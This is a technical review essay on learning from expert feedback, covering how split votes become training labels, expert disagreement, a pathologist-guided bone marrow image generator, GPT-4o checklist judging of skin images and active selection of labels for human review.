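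Peng, Das and colleagues conclude that choices can reveal preferences that people find hard to describe. Some designers who said they liked minimal screens, for example, chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier. However, the study did not include a version of the winning system that lacked the eight choices. Such a version could still have used all the earlier designers' verdicts, and the offline results suggest that it might have done nearly as well.

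### What a three-to-two vote teaches

Suppose five designers compare screens A and B, and three prefer A. Let g be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, so σ(g) is the predicted probability that a designer prefers A. A developer could train on this pair in at least four ways.

The table shows how strongly each option pushes the gap at two points in training. With a Bradley-Terry loss, the push is the label (1 for A, 0 for B) minus the predicted probability of A. A positive number widens the gap in A's favour.

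| Option | Push when g = 0 | Push when g = 2 | Where g settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label: A wins | +0.50 | +0.12 | It keeps rising |
| Soft label: 60% prefer A | +0.10 | −0.28 | 0.41 |
| Majority label with weight 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.02 | It keeps rising |
| One model per designer | +0.50 in three models, −0.50 in two | +0.12 in three, −0.88 in two | It rises in three and falls in two |

A majority label is the same for a split vote as for a unanimous one. Training on it keeps pushing the model towards certainty that every expert prefers the majority's choice, although other comparisons in the data and limits on training will usually stop the model from becoming that certain.

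A soft label is the share of judges who preferred an output. The loss becomes

loss = −0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g),

which is smallest when σ(g) is 0.6, or g is 0.41. If the gap grows beyond that, training pulls it back. Counting the five votes as five separate training examples has the same effect.

Weighting by agreement keeps the majority label but counts close votes less. One natural weight is the winning margin divided by the number of votes, here 1/5. At the start of training, this pushes the model toward the majority's choice as strongly as the soft label does, but the push never reverses. The weight only makes the pair count less, while the soft label trains the model to score the two screens as nearly equal.

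A developer could also weight each label by the strength of the designer's preference. In DesignPref, designers tended to express strong preferences more often on the types of screen where they agreed more (a correlation of 0.774 across 20 types), so strong preferences may be more reliable. But some designers used "much better" much more often than others, so the weights would need rescaling for each person to keep those designers' labels from dominating.

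With one model per designer, no model receives contradictory labels for this pair, but each is trained on only a fifth of the votes. The developer also has to decide whose model to use. That choice is simple if the designer is also the user, but a bank with a million customers would need some way to match customers to designers.

The choice of loss can undo a soft label. DesignPref's pooled model trained on every designer's vote, but with a margin loss that only asks the preferred screen to lead by some margin m. While g lies between −m and m, the average loss for a three-to-two vote is

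0.6(m − g) + 0.4(m + g) = m − 0.2g.

This loss keeps falling until g reaches m, so the model learns the same gap as it would from a majority label. The slightly larger margin for strong preferences hardly changes this. A pooled model with a Bradley-Terry loss would have been a fairer test of what a model can learn from everyone's labels.

A soft label also doesn't guarantee that the generator will keep producing both screens. Suppose the starting generator produces A and B equally often, ignoring all other outputs. After training with a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal generator favours A by a factor of exp(0.41/β). When β is 1, it produces A 60% of the time, which matches the vote, but when β is 0.1, it produces A about 98% of the time and the minority's preferred screen almost disappears.

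Five votes also give a poor estimate of the true share, since five coin tosses often split three to two. Even an accurate 60% could mean either that every designer was unsure or that two camps held firm, opposite views.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared training a reward model, in this case an 8-billion-parameter language model, on majority labels and on individual votes. In one dataset, training on every vote lowered the average predicted probability for the higher-scoring answer from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs with high agreement. But both versions favoured one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones. They then had the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. This identified contested pairs better, with a gain of 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could send such pairs to more experts or leave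 them out of training.

A different form of feedback can avoid some of these choices, since two designers' edits can both count as improvements on the original.

### When stated criteria make the model worse

Experts would have much less labelling to do if they could write down how they judge. In May 2026, Lin, Hirota and colleagues tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts who had scored patent-based business proposals on six criteria, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Three of the experts were language-technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry.

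The researchers used model editing to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 score as each expert would. Model editing, which was developed mainly for correcting facts, changes a small part of a network and is meant to leave the rest of its knowledge unchanged. One version used the expert's professional background, a second added the criteria the expert had described in a questionnaire, and a third also included the expert's explanations of sample scores.

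Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. On average, accuracy fell by about three percentage points. When the explanations were added as well, accuracy averaged about five points below the background-only version. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they cannot easily put into words.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If the criteria made no difference, at least seven of the eight changes would still go in the same direction about 7% of the time. For two of the seven experts whose accuracy fell, the drop is consistent with a change in a single score. The study covers only text and one fairly small model. The experts also filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so they may have described views they formed later or made their reasons neater than they were.

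The technique itself may be at fault. Even with background information alone, the edited model missed the expert's score by two or more points 41.6% of the time. Accuracy on innovativeness averaged 4.1%, below the 10% expected from random guessing on a ten-point scale, so the model was probably using the scale differently from the experts. The researchers did not report results for the obvious alternative of putting each expert's criteria in the prompt.

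Written guidance worked better for the non-experts in Sci-VBench, but each guide covered a single request, while Lin and colleagues' experts had to explain how they judge proposals in general. People may find it much easier to say what is wrong with one example than to state the rule behind all their judgements.

The experts' own scores also changed over time. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. The paper doesn't report how many scores this covers, and given these percentages it could be as few as eight. The experts also didn't repeat any scores after a day or two, so we can't distinguish a change of mind from ordinary inconsistency.

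### One professional standard or several

The best argument for a shared standard is that some questions have a correct answer regardless of what the expert prefers, such as whether a poster contains the requested address. When experts disagree on such a question, the developer should find out who is right and correct the label. A shared standard also lets a developer combine scarce labels from many experts and gives users consistent results.

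The argument for keeping experts' differences is that a majority vote can discard a good option. If 11 designers prefer a sparse pricing page and 9 prefer a detailed one, a model that learns only to make sparse pages will disappoint many users and give them no sign that competent designers were divided.

Agreement in DesignPref varied with the type of screen in a way that fits both arguments. Designers agreed 72% of the time about forms, but only 54% to 57% about camera screens, media players and login pages. Each of the 20 types had only about 30 pairs, so the exact order is uncertain. Designers probably agreed more about forms because forms have a clear purpose and fewer sensible layouts. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, found a similar pattern among AI judges. Scoring guides based on specialist knowledge raised agreement by 22% in education and 27% in academic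 work, but lowered it in more subjective fields.

Many outputs need both common rules and personal preferences. In the personalisation study, designers who liked expressive screens still rejected ones with weak contrast. A developer could therefore apply common rules to legibility, missing content and factual errors, then use personal preferences to choose among the outputs that pass. Personal models are best suited to colour, density, illustration and tone, especially where users can see several versions and pick one.

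Professional training and high stakes do not guarantee a shared standard, however. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. The psychiatrists used the same calibrated instructions, but their intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, where 1 means perfect agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

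Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging nor a larger panel would resolve such differences. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three experts, each representing a different approach. A larger panel could show how common each approach is. But averaging the experts' scores might well reward a compromise that none of them would use with a patient, and a person in crisis should not have to choose between clinical philosophies. So whoever deploys the model would need to choose an approach with clinicians, publish it, and ask the experts to judge responses against it.

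## Training an image generator on a pathologist's verdicts

A developer who uses only one expert avoids disagreement between experts, but can't tell whether a second expert would have given the same verdicts. Sun, Goldgof and colleagues used one expert in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (2023), an early study that both collected expert verdicts and used them to change a generator. A pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue, marked 3,936 generated pictures of bone marrow cells as plausible or implausible.

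The image generator was meant to produce training data for other medical models. Regulations limit the sharing of patient images, and specialists' labels are expensive. Generated images could make up for the shortage, but only if the cells in them have the features that doctors use to tell cells apart.

### One verdict for seven criteria

The researchers started with 160 real pictures of single cells for each of 16 cell types, including red and white blood cells at several stages of maturity. Specialists had agreed on the pictures' labels. The researchers trained a diffusion model on 128 pictures of each type, or 2,048 in total, and kept the other 512 for testing. Each picture is only 64 by 64 pixels.

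Users of this generator name a cell type instead of writing a description, because existing text-image models performed poorly on bone marrow vocabulary. Sun and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a large public image generator, but it produced cells in an artistic style that the expert could not recognise as realistic.

The pathologist checked seven things: the size of the cell, the shape and size of its nucleus, the ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus), the colour and consistency of the cytoplasm, the pattern of the chromatin (the DNA and proteins in the nucleus), inclusions, and granules. The pathologist judged a picture implausible if it had even one fault. Typical objections were that a nucleus should have had two lobes, or that a red blood cell was not red enough.

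To save time, the pathologist recorded only the final verdict, so a cell with a slightly wrong colour has the same label as one with a completely wrong nucleus. The paper doesn't report how long the labelling took, but at ten seconds a picture, it would have been about 11 hours.

Only 1,484 of the pictures, or 38%, passed. The rate ranged from 14% for basophils, a kind of white blood cell, to 55% for one type of young red blood cell. When a generator fails this often, yes-or-no verdicts have an advantage over rankings. If the pathologist had compared randomly chosen pairs of pictures, both would have been implausible about 39% of the time, but the pathologist would still have had to pick one as the better picture.

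### Real cells under false names

The reward model uses ResNeXt-50, an image network that the researchers had already trained to recognise cell types. It turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a smaller network takes those numbers and the requested cell type and predicts the pathologist's verdict. With x for the picture, c for the cell type, y for the verdict (1 for implausible, 0 for plausible) and h for the prediction, the loss is

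loss = Σ (y − h(x, c))² over generated pictures + λ Σ (y − h(x, c))² over real pictures,

where λ sets how much the real pictures count.

The pathologist had not judged the real pictures, so the researchers created verdicts for them. They labelled each real picture with a randomly chosen cell type and set y to 1 if the label was wrong. A real picture of a monocyte labelled as a neutrophil therefore counted as implausible. This trains the reward model to check that a cell matches the requested type, without taking extra expert time.

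With 16 types, a randomly chosen name is wrong 15 times out of 16. One pass over the 2,048 real pictures would add about 1,920 implausible examples and 128 plausible ones, bringing the share of implausible examples in the whole set to 73%. The paper does not report how accurately the reward model predicted verdicts on pictures it had not seen, so it is unclear how well the model learned the seven criteria.

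### A weight that points the wrong way

The next step was reward-weighted fine-tuning. The objective in the paper is

loss = average over generated pictures of [−h(x, c) log p(x | c)] + γ × average over real pictures of [−log p(x | c)].

Here p(x | c) is the probability that the generator gives picture x when asked for cell type c. The second term keeps the generator close to real cells, and γ controls the strength of that term.

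The first term contains a mistake. Since h is high for implausible pictures, the formula gives the most weight to the pictures that the pathologist would reject, and training on it would make them more common. The same mistake appears in the June 2023 preprint and in the published conference paper. The weight should be the predicted probability that the picture is plausible, which is 1 − h:

loss = average over generated pictures of [−(1 − h(x, c)) log p(x | c)] + γ × average over real pictures of [−log p(x | c)].

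Suppose the reward model estimates a 20% chance that one picture is implausible and a 90% chance that another is. The first formula gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.9, so the worse picture has four and a half times as much influence. The corrected formula gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.1.

This is almost certainly an error in the notation, not the experiment. The appendix describes a reward model that predicts whether a pathologist would call the image plausible, and the generator could hardly have improved as it did if training had favoured images the pathologist would reject. *Doctor Approved* (2025), a dermatology study that used an AI judge, defines its reward in the correct direction.

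A diffusion model doesn't provide log p directly, so the pseudocode in the appendix uses the ordinary training loss instead. It multiplies that loss by the reward if the image is generated and by a constant if the image is real.

Even the corrected objective only gives implausible pictures less weight, although Sun and colleagues write that it penalises them. The reward model therefore has to separate good pictures from bad ones quite sharply. If the generator reproduced the weighted set of generated pictures exactly, plausible ones would need about five times the average weight of implausible ones to raise their share from 38% to 75%. In practice, the real pictures in the second term would account for some of the increase.

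### From 21% plausible to 75%

For the final evaluation, the untuned and fine-tuned generators each made 400 pictures, 25 per cell type. A pathologist judged 84 (21%) of the untuned generator's pictures plausible, compared with 301 (75%) of the fine-tuned generator's, and the share rose for every cell type.

But the untuned generator had scored 38% when the researchers collected the verdicts. The table shows some of the cell types whose scores changed most and least between the two occasions.

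| Cell type | Untuned, during collection | Untuned, final evaluation | Fine-tuned, final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basophil | 14% | 16% | 100% |
| Mast cell | 34% | 40% | 92% |
| Basophilic normoblast (immature red cell) | 19% | 28% | 64% |
| Polychromatophilic erythrocyte (young red cell) | 55% | 20% | 76% |
| Myeloid blast (very immature white cell) | 54% | 20% | 84% |
| Myelocyte (immature white cell) | 51% | 8% | 56% |
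| Monocyte | 32% | 12% | 40% |
| All 16 types | 38% | 21% | 75% |

The drop of 17 points is more than six standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The mix of cell types can't explain it either, because the collection rate is still 37% when every type counts equally. Four types have fewer than 256 labelled pictures, which leaves the set 160 short of 4,096. Even if the researchers had discarded all 160 missing pictures as hopeless before the labelling, the rate with them included would have been 36%.

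A stricter judge is a more likely reason. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025), two radiologists rated generated X-rays for the same 150 cases on a scale from −2 to 2, and their averages were 1.41 and 0.49. They agreed much more closely on the difference between generators, with one rating the new generator 0.68 points above an older one and the other rating it 0.63 above. So a strict judge can lower every score and still measure an improvement correctly.

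Strictness alone does not fit the bone marrow figures well. It should have lowered the rate for every cell type, but five types scored higher in the final evaluation than during collection, while myelocytes fell from 51% to 8%. Some of this is noise, because there were only 25 pictures per type. But it looks more like the judge had different standards for particular cells. That judge could be a second pathologist, or the first one after a change of mind.

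The judge may also have seen the two sets of pictures together. The untuned generator's cells would then have looked worse by comparison, and the measured improvement would be too large.

Sun and colleagues don't say whether the evaluator was the pathologist who labelled the training pictures, or whether the evaluator knew which generator made each picture. If it was the same person, the result shows that the generator learned one pathologist's standards, and another pathologist might reject more of its cells. The researchers themselves describe the improvement as success in learning the pathologist's preferences. If the evaluator knew which generator made each picture, hopes for the project could have influenced the verdicts on borderline pictures.

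A more cautious starting point of 38% reduces the gain from 54 points to 37. The final rate exceeds the collection rate for every cell type, but only slightly for myelocytes (56% against 51%).

The evaluation also included no images of real cells, so we don't know what share of them the pathologist would have passed. If it were 80%, the fine-tuned generator would be close to perfect. Later studies have used stronger designs. For *AURAD* (2025), a generator of chest X-rays, three radiologists not involved in its development rated a random mix of real and generated images without knowing which were which. *Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models for Heterogeneous Tissue Synthesis in Histopathology* (2025) also compared synthetic images with real ones, in a blinded evaluation of 120 tissue images.

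### Did the cells become more alike?

A generator may learn to avoid mistakes by making the same few safe pictures. Sun and colleagues checked for this with three measures. Each uses a network to turn generated and real pictures into lists of numbers, then compares the two sets.

Precision and coverage both use a ball around each real picture that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision measures realism as the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one of these balls. Coverage is the share of real pictures whose ball contains at least one generated picture. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside balls drawn around the generated ones. Coverage and recall both measure variety.

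| Generator | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 68.1 | 52.0 | 57.0 |
| Automatic feedback | 74.8 | 43.9 | 61.3 |
| Pathologist's feedback | 81.0 | 56.7 | 84.6 |

The pathologist's feedback raised all three measures. Recall rose much less than coverage, perhaps because odd pictures can inflate recall. A strange cell that resembles no other generated cell has a large ball around it, which may contain many real pictures. Fine-tuning should remove such cells, and removing them would limit the rise in recall.

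The automatic feedback came from a classifier, which steered the generator towards cells that it classified as the requested type. This made the pictures more realistic but lowered recall by eight points. A classifier gives its highest confidence scores to typical examples, so the feedback may have pushed the generator away from unusual but genuine cells.

It's harder to say why the pathologist's verdicts would increase variety, since variety was not one of the seven criteria. The increase may also have come from the second term of the objective, which trained the generator further on real pictures. A version with that extra training and no verdicts would have separated the two effects.

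### Training a classifier on generated cells

The study's best evidence comes from a downstream test, which measures how well a model trained on generated data performs on real data. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier to recognise the 16 cell types from different sets of pictures, each with 128 pictures per type, and tested it on the 512 real pictures they had held out. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the generated pictures, so an unblinded evaluator could not have influenced it.

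The main measure is F1, which combines the share of the classifier's assignments to a cell type that are correct with the share of cells of that type that it finds. The table also shows what share of the gap between untuned generated pictures and real ones each method closed.

| Pictures used to train the classifier | F1 | Real cells classified correctly, out of 512 | Share of F1 gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
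| Generated, no feedback | 60.3 | 314 | 0% |
| Generated, automatic feedback | 63.5 | 331 | 17% |
| Generated, pathologist's verdicts only | 71.8 | 365 | 61% |
| Generated, verdicts and misnamed real pictures | 75.8 | 387 | 83% |
| Real | 79.0 | 405 | 100% |

For the full method, the calculation is (75.80 − 60.33) / (79.03 − 60.33) = 0.83.

The counts in the third column are not in the paper but follow from its figures. The paper's reported accuracies, between 95.2% and 97.4%, seem far too high next to these F1 scores unless each picture counts as 16 yes-or-no questions, one per cell type. The values in the "precision" column correspond to whole numbers of test pictures, and those numbers reproduce the reported accuracies exactly, so "precision" here must mean the ordinary share of correct answers.

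A difference of fewer than about 25 to 30 correct answers between two classifiers could be chance, although the margin is probably somewhat smaller because all the classifiers were given the same test. The full method's 73 extra correct answers are well beyond that margin. But the automatic feedback added only 17, the misnamed real pictures added 22, and the remaining gap to real data is 18, so each of these differences could be mostly chance.

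Training the classifiers adds more uncertainty. In the appendix, a classifier trained on the untuned generator's pictures has an F1 of 56.8, compared with 60.3 in the main results. The paper does not explain this difference, which is larger than the gain from automatic feedback.

The comparison between the pathologist and the automatic feedback is also not quite fair, because the automatic version used a different training method as well as a different source of feedback. To isolate the pathologist's value, the researchers could have trained a reward model only on the misnamed real pictures, which need no expert, and used it in the same reward-weighted objective.

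The best classifier was still the one trained on real pictures, which the researchers already had. The generated pictures would be useful if a hospital could share them when it could not share the originals, or if adding them to real pictures improved a classifier further. The paper tests neither possibility. It reports no check for near-copies of patients' cells, which a generator trained on 128 pictures per type could well produce, and no classifier trained on real and generated pictures together.

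### How many verdicts were enough

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10% and 50% of the pathologist's verdicts, or about 394 and 1,968 pictures. The classifiers improved with each increase, and the team described the impact of even 10% as significant. The results appear only in a plot, so the exact relation between the number of verdicts and the gain remains uncertain.

If the results hold up, about an hour of a pathologist's time would be useful. But a random tenth of the verdicts would include only about three plausible basophils, so the outcome may depend heavily on which pictures are sampled. The researchers don't report repeating the test with different samples.

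The experiment also had a 0% condition. The paper does not explain whether this means the untuned generator or one fine-tuned with a reward model trained only on real pictures. The second would provide the missing comparison for measuring the value of the pathologist's feedback.

The number of good examples of a cell type does not seem to determine how much that type improves. The pathologist judged only 29 basophils plausible during collection, yet all 25 basophils from the fine-tuned generator were plausible. Myelocytes had 131 plausible examples, but only 56% of the fine-tuned generator's myelocytes were plausible. Some cell types may be harder to generate, or harder to judge consistently.

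### Teaching the generator a new distinction

The original labels put all mature neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, in one group. Doctors often need to distinguish band neutrophils, which have a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, from segmented ones, whose nucleus has several lobes, because a high share of band cells can be a sign of acute infection.

The pathologist labelled the two subtypes, and the researchers trained a classifier on those labels. They kept the fine-tuning loss based on plausibility and added a second copy that used the classifier's output as the reward. Users could then ask the generator for either subtype.

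The paper reports 71.9% accuracy, 68.0% precision and 82.8% recall for the new subtypes. These figures fit a test of 128 pictures, 64 of each subtype, in which the classifier correctly identified 53 of one subtype and mislabelled 25 of the other. The study's test set had only 32 real neutrophils, so most or all of the 128 pictures were probably generated. The generator had clearly learned something about the distinction, but it or the classifier checking it still made many mistakes. The paper doesn't report how many subtype labels the pathologist provided.

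### What a 64-pixel cell can show

A 64-by-64-pixel image is large enough to show a cell's size and colour and the shape of its nucleus, but fine chromatin and small, pale granules are harder to see. If a cell 15 micrometres wide filled the frame, each pixel would cover about 0.23 micrometres, and a small granule might take up only a pixel or two. The pathologist could have passed some cells because their faults were too small to see.

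The pictures also show single cells from slides that the researchers chose for their normal appearance, all from one medical centre. The study therefore did not test diseased cells, although the reasons for doing it included diagnosing blood cancers and helping with rare diseases.

Larger medical images can contain errors that an image of a single cell can't. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) describes generated ultrasound images that combine a picture of an artery with two displays of blood flow. Each part was recognisable, but the parts did not always match one another or the intended degree of narrowing. An expert could mark such an image as wrong with a yes-or-no verdict, but the reward model would have to learn how distant parts of the image relate, probably from no more verdicts than Sun and colleagues had for their cells.

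### Later generators trained on clinicians' judgements

Later researchers have repeated the bone marrow result only in part. *PrefPaint* (Bui, Phung and colleagues, 2025) instead used colonoscopy pictures with polyps, growths in the bowel that can develop into cancer. Its generator does inpainting, filling in a region that the user has marked on an existing picture. Medical experts gave each result a like or a dislike on a website, and a round of fine-tuning then took up to 20 minutes on a machine with one graphics card.

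The image generator was trained with D3PO, a form of DPO for diffusion models. D3PO applies the DPO loss to single denoising steps because their probabilities are practical to compute, unlike that of the finished picture. It compares a step that led to a preferred picture with one that led to a rejected picture. Every step that led to a preferred picture is treated as good, even if it didn't improve the picture. The loss also needs one preferred and one rejected picture, so a batch in which the expert rejects everything has no pairs to learn from. With reward-weighted fine-tuning, those verdicts would still help to train the reward model.

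Twenty-eight people, three of them doctors, rated the results of four methods from 1 to 5. The doctors gave the feedback-trained generator 3.7 for flat polyps and 3.5 for polyps on a stalk, and gave the three alternatives between 1.6 and 2.0. The other participants gave the alternatives higher averages, from 2.8 to 3.3, so they seem to have missed faults that the doctors noticed.

This is encouraging, but much weaker evidence than the classifier test on bone marrow cells. Bui and colleagues don't report how many verdicts they collected, how many experts gave them, or whether the three doctors were among those experts. Two of the alternatives were general-purpose generators without medical fine-tuning, and the comparison didn't include the researchers' own generator as it was just before the feedback. They say their purpose was to create training data for polyp detection, but they didn't train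 a detector.

Much of the other recent work uses software instead of experts to judge images. *RL4Med-DDPO* (2025) rewards a skin-image generator according to how many requested attributes a classifier finds in the result. *CRAFT* (2026) takes its reward from a fixed model that processes images and text. *MedicalDPO* (2026), which turns CT scans into PET scans, bases its preferences on spatial, intensity and structural fidelity. *Compositional Reward Models for Conditional Medical Image Generation* (2026) describes such automatic scorers as common in the field.

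These methods can score far more images than a pathologist could, and some may work well, but none of this work tests whether the gain from clinicians' own verdicts grows with more clinicians, more labels or larger images. The ultrasound study did ask experts for comments. They pointed out implausible-looking stones, and targeted editing then made selected images more plausible. The study leaves to future work a larger role for clinicians, such as guiding the editing and deciding which images to exclude.

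## Stretching a small amount of expert feedback

The pathologist in the bone marrow study judged every generated image used as feedback. A developer who cannot afford that much expert time can reduce the amount needed in several ways. Experts can write down their criteria for an AI judge to apply, or label only the cases that are hard for a model. The developer can also train a reward model mostly on comparisons of text, which are plentiful, or have a language model infer the criteria from a small number of labelled pairs.

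### A dermatologist's checklists, applied by GPT-4o

*Doctor Approved* tests expert-written criteria with MAGIC, a method that generates photos of skin diseases for training a diagnostic classifier. A dermatologist wrote a checklist for each of 20 conditions, with one line on each of location, lesion type, shape and size, colour, and texture. An image of acne, for example, should show the face, forehead, chest, shoulders or upper back, with blackheads, whiteheads or inflamed pimples. The researchers chose conditions that had many photos and good public descriptions from sources such as the Mayo Clinic.

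They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on real photos of the 20 conditions. To make a new image, the generator takes a real photo of one condition, adds a limited amount of noise, then removes the noise while steering the image toward a different condition. The arm or face in the photo mostly stays the same while the lesion changes.

During training, the generator made two images from each photo. GPT-4o checked each image separately against the target condition's checklist and answered yes or no to every item. The image with more yes answers won, unless neither had more than two, in which case both lost. If they tied on three or more, both won. Images scoring 1 and 2 therefore both lost, which avoided rewarding the better of two bad images.

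GPT-4o judged 1,024 pairs in this way. Only one image won in 397 pairs, both won in 295, and both lost in 332. DPO learns from the contrast between a winner and a loser, so the other 627 pairs should have contributed little or nothing. The researchers applied the DPO loss to single denoising steps, following the D3PO method. They also tried reward-weighted fine-tuning, with a reward model trained on the same scores.

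GPT-4o answered 10,240 yes-or-no questions, while the dermatologist wrote 100 lines of criteria. But medical experts later answered the same five questions about 200 images from each of five generation methods, giving 5,000 answers in all. Labelling the whole training set themselves would have taken about twice that effort. The saving would be much larger for a developer who reused the checklists on hundreds of thousands of images.

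### Separating the feedback from the extra images

The headline gain of 9.02 points compares a classifier trained on real photos and MAGIC's images with one trained on real photos alone. Part of that gain could come from having more images, so the useful baseline is a classifier trained on real photos and synthetic images made in the same way by a generator that received no feedback. The table gives accuracy on 3,100 real test photos for a small classifier, ResNet18, and a stronger one, DINOv2. The last column gives results when only 310 labelled photos were available for training, about 15 per condition.

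| Training images | ResNet18, 3,100 photos | DINOv2, 3,100 photos | DINOv2, 310 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 29.31% | 49.89% | 26.45% |
| Real and synthetic, no feedback | 31.45% | 50.71% | 30.10% |
| Real and synthetic, reward-weighted feedback | 33.49% | 51.16% | – |
| Real and synthetic, DPO feedback | 38.33% | 55.01% | 37.39% |
| The same, plus 310 unlabelled photos | – | – | 40.34% |
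| Gain from DPO feedback alone | 6.88 points | 4.30 points | 7.29 points |

So synthetic images without feedback account for 2.14 of the 9.02 points, and feedback accounts for the other 6.88. Of the 13.89 points reported for the small training set, 3.65 come from synthetic images, 7.29 from feedback and 2.95 from unlabelled photos. During feedback training, GPT-4o checks the new image only against the target condition, so MAGIC can use unlabelled photos.

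With a test set of this size, differences of less than about 2.5 points could be due to chance. The gains from DPO feedback are clearly larger than that, but reward-weighted feedback improved on synthetic images alone by only 2.04 and 0.45 points. The reward-weighted results also contain at least one probable error, because the paper lists the same accuracy, F1, precision and recall for DINOv2 with reward-weighted training as for a separate experiment with simpler checklists.

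That experiment replaced the five-part checklists with a single sentence per condition, also written by experts. With ResNet18, accuracy reached only 32.83%, 1.38 points above synthetic images without feedback. Since GPT-4o and the training method stayed the same, this suggests the detail in the checklists mattered. However, five questions also produce a finer score than one. If the single sentence usually led to the same answer for both images, DPO would have had fewer pairs with a winner to learn from, regardless of the medical value of the extra detail.

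The study does not test whether a dermatologist had to write the checklists. A medical student, or GPT-4o itself, might have written similar ones from the same public descriptions. Conditions without such descriptions would be a harder test, and expert knowledge should matter most for them.

The benefit of feedback was also smaller than the benefit of a better classifier. DINOv2 trained on real photos alone scored more than 11 points higher than ResNet18 trained with MAGIC's images. On SCIN, a second collection of skin photos, feedback added 5.3 points for ResNet18 and 3.5 for DINOv2 over synthetic images alone. The test set had only 340 photos, so either difference could be due to chance.

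### Whether GPT-4o and the dermatologists agreed

Experts found that 55.5% of the images from the DPO version met at least three of the five criteria, compared with 38.9% after reward-weighted training and 18.5% without feedback. When the generator worked from a text prompt without a starting photo, the share was 2.0%. Because experts also saw an improvement, the training did more than exploit quirks in GPT-4o's scoring.

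But nearly half the DPO images still failed at least three criteria. The experts also used the same checklists that had guided the training, so their scores would not reflect any fault not on the checklists. They did not judge whether each image was medically plausible overall.

The paper's evaluation does not report how often GPT-4o and a dermatologist gave the same answer about an image. This is surprising because the experts had already supplied 5,000 answers, and running GPT-4o on those images would have cost very little. The paper describes overseeing GPT-4o's feedback as one of the experts' two main tasks, but does not report how many scores they checked or changed.

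Some criteria would be hard for any judge to check. The checklist for actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, specifies a lesion usually under 2.5 cm with a surface like sandpaper. A judge can't reliably tell the size from a photo without a ruler, and can't feel the skin. All five lines of the checklist count equally, so an image with the wrong type of lesion can score higher than one with the right type if it does better on colour and texture.

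### Choosing which cases to send to a person

Active selection has experts check the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI judge has labelled six pairs of images and an expert has time to check two. The developer trains a reward model on the six labels, though in practice there would be thousands. For each pair, the developer takes the reward model's score for the image the judge preferred and subtracts its score for the other image. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this difference into a probability that the label is wrong.

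| Pair | Gap | Chance that the label is wrong | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 11% | Keep the label |
| B | 1.6 | 17% | Keep the label |
| C | 0.9 | 29% | Leave out for now |
| D | 0.1 | 48% | Ask the expert |
| E | −0.3 | 57% | Ask the expert |
| F | −2.4 | 92% | Reverse the label automatically |

If these probabilities are right, the six labels contain about 2.5 errors on average. Checking two pairs at random would leave 1.7. Checking D and E and reversing F would leave about 0.65.

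The reward model can disagree with labels it was trained on because it has to fit all of them at once. An occasional mistake conflicts with the pattern in the other labels, so it gets a low or negative gap. Selecting pairs by gap therefore finds occasional mistakes well, but it works poorly for mistakes the AI judge makes every time, because these become part of the pattern. If the judge always prefers cells with the wrong kind of nucleus, the reward model learns the same preference and gives those pairs large positive gaps, so the expert never sees them.

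In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used this approach on two public text datasets, HH-RLHF (161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers) and TL;DR (93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts). GPT-4o labelled a random quarter of each dataset, and a reward model ranked the pairs by gap. The researchers used the points where the curve of ranked gaps bends sharply to decide which labels to keep, reverse or send to a person.

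They then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, and repeated the process. Each round added human labels for 4% of the quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. Each human label appeared four times in the training data so that the far more numerous AI labels would not outweigh the human ones. The final reward model labelled the complete dataset.

With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model reached 89.6% test accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With human labels for 7% of TL;DR, it reached 88.0%, compared with 78.8%. The researchers then used DPO to train a language model on each fully labelled dataset, and an AI judge compared the resulting models with a version that had received only ordinary fine-tuning. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on selectively corrected labels won 58.1% of comparisons, while one trained entirely on human labels won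 55.7%. On TL;DR, the two models won 62.3% and 60.2%.

### What the 6% figure leaves out

None of the human labels came from experts in the sense used here. Xu and colleagues recruited no new annotators and took a label from the dataset whenever the method required a human one. Before doing this, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as correct throughout.

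Their reason was that the original labels contain many mistakes, and models trained with DPO on the changed labels did perform better. But changing them makes the 6% figure hard to apply elsewhere, because the supposedly small set of human labels already drew on information from every label in the dataset. The changes also removed the judgements that are hardest for a reward model to reproduce, so a test accuracy near 90% was easier to reach than it would be with real annotators.

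These small percentages are also large in absolute terms. Six per cent of HH-RLHF is about 9,700 comparisons and 7% of TL;DR is about 6,500, both more than the 3,936 verdicts in the bone marrow study. The experiment gives no evidence that 60 expert labels would be enough for a developer with 1,000 unlabelled pairs.

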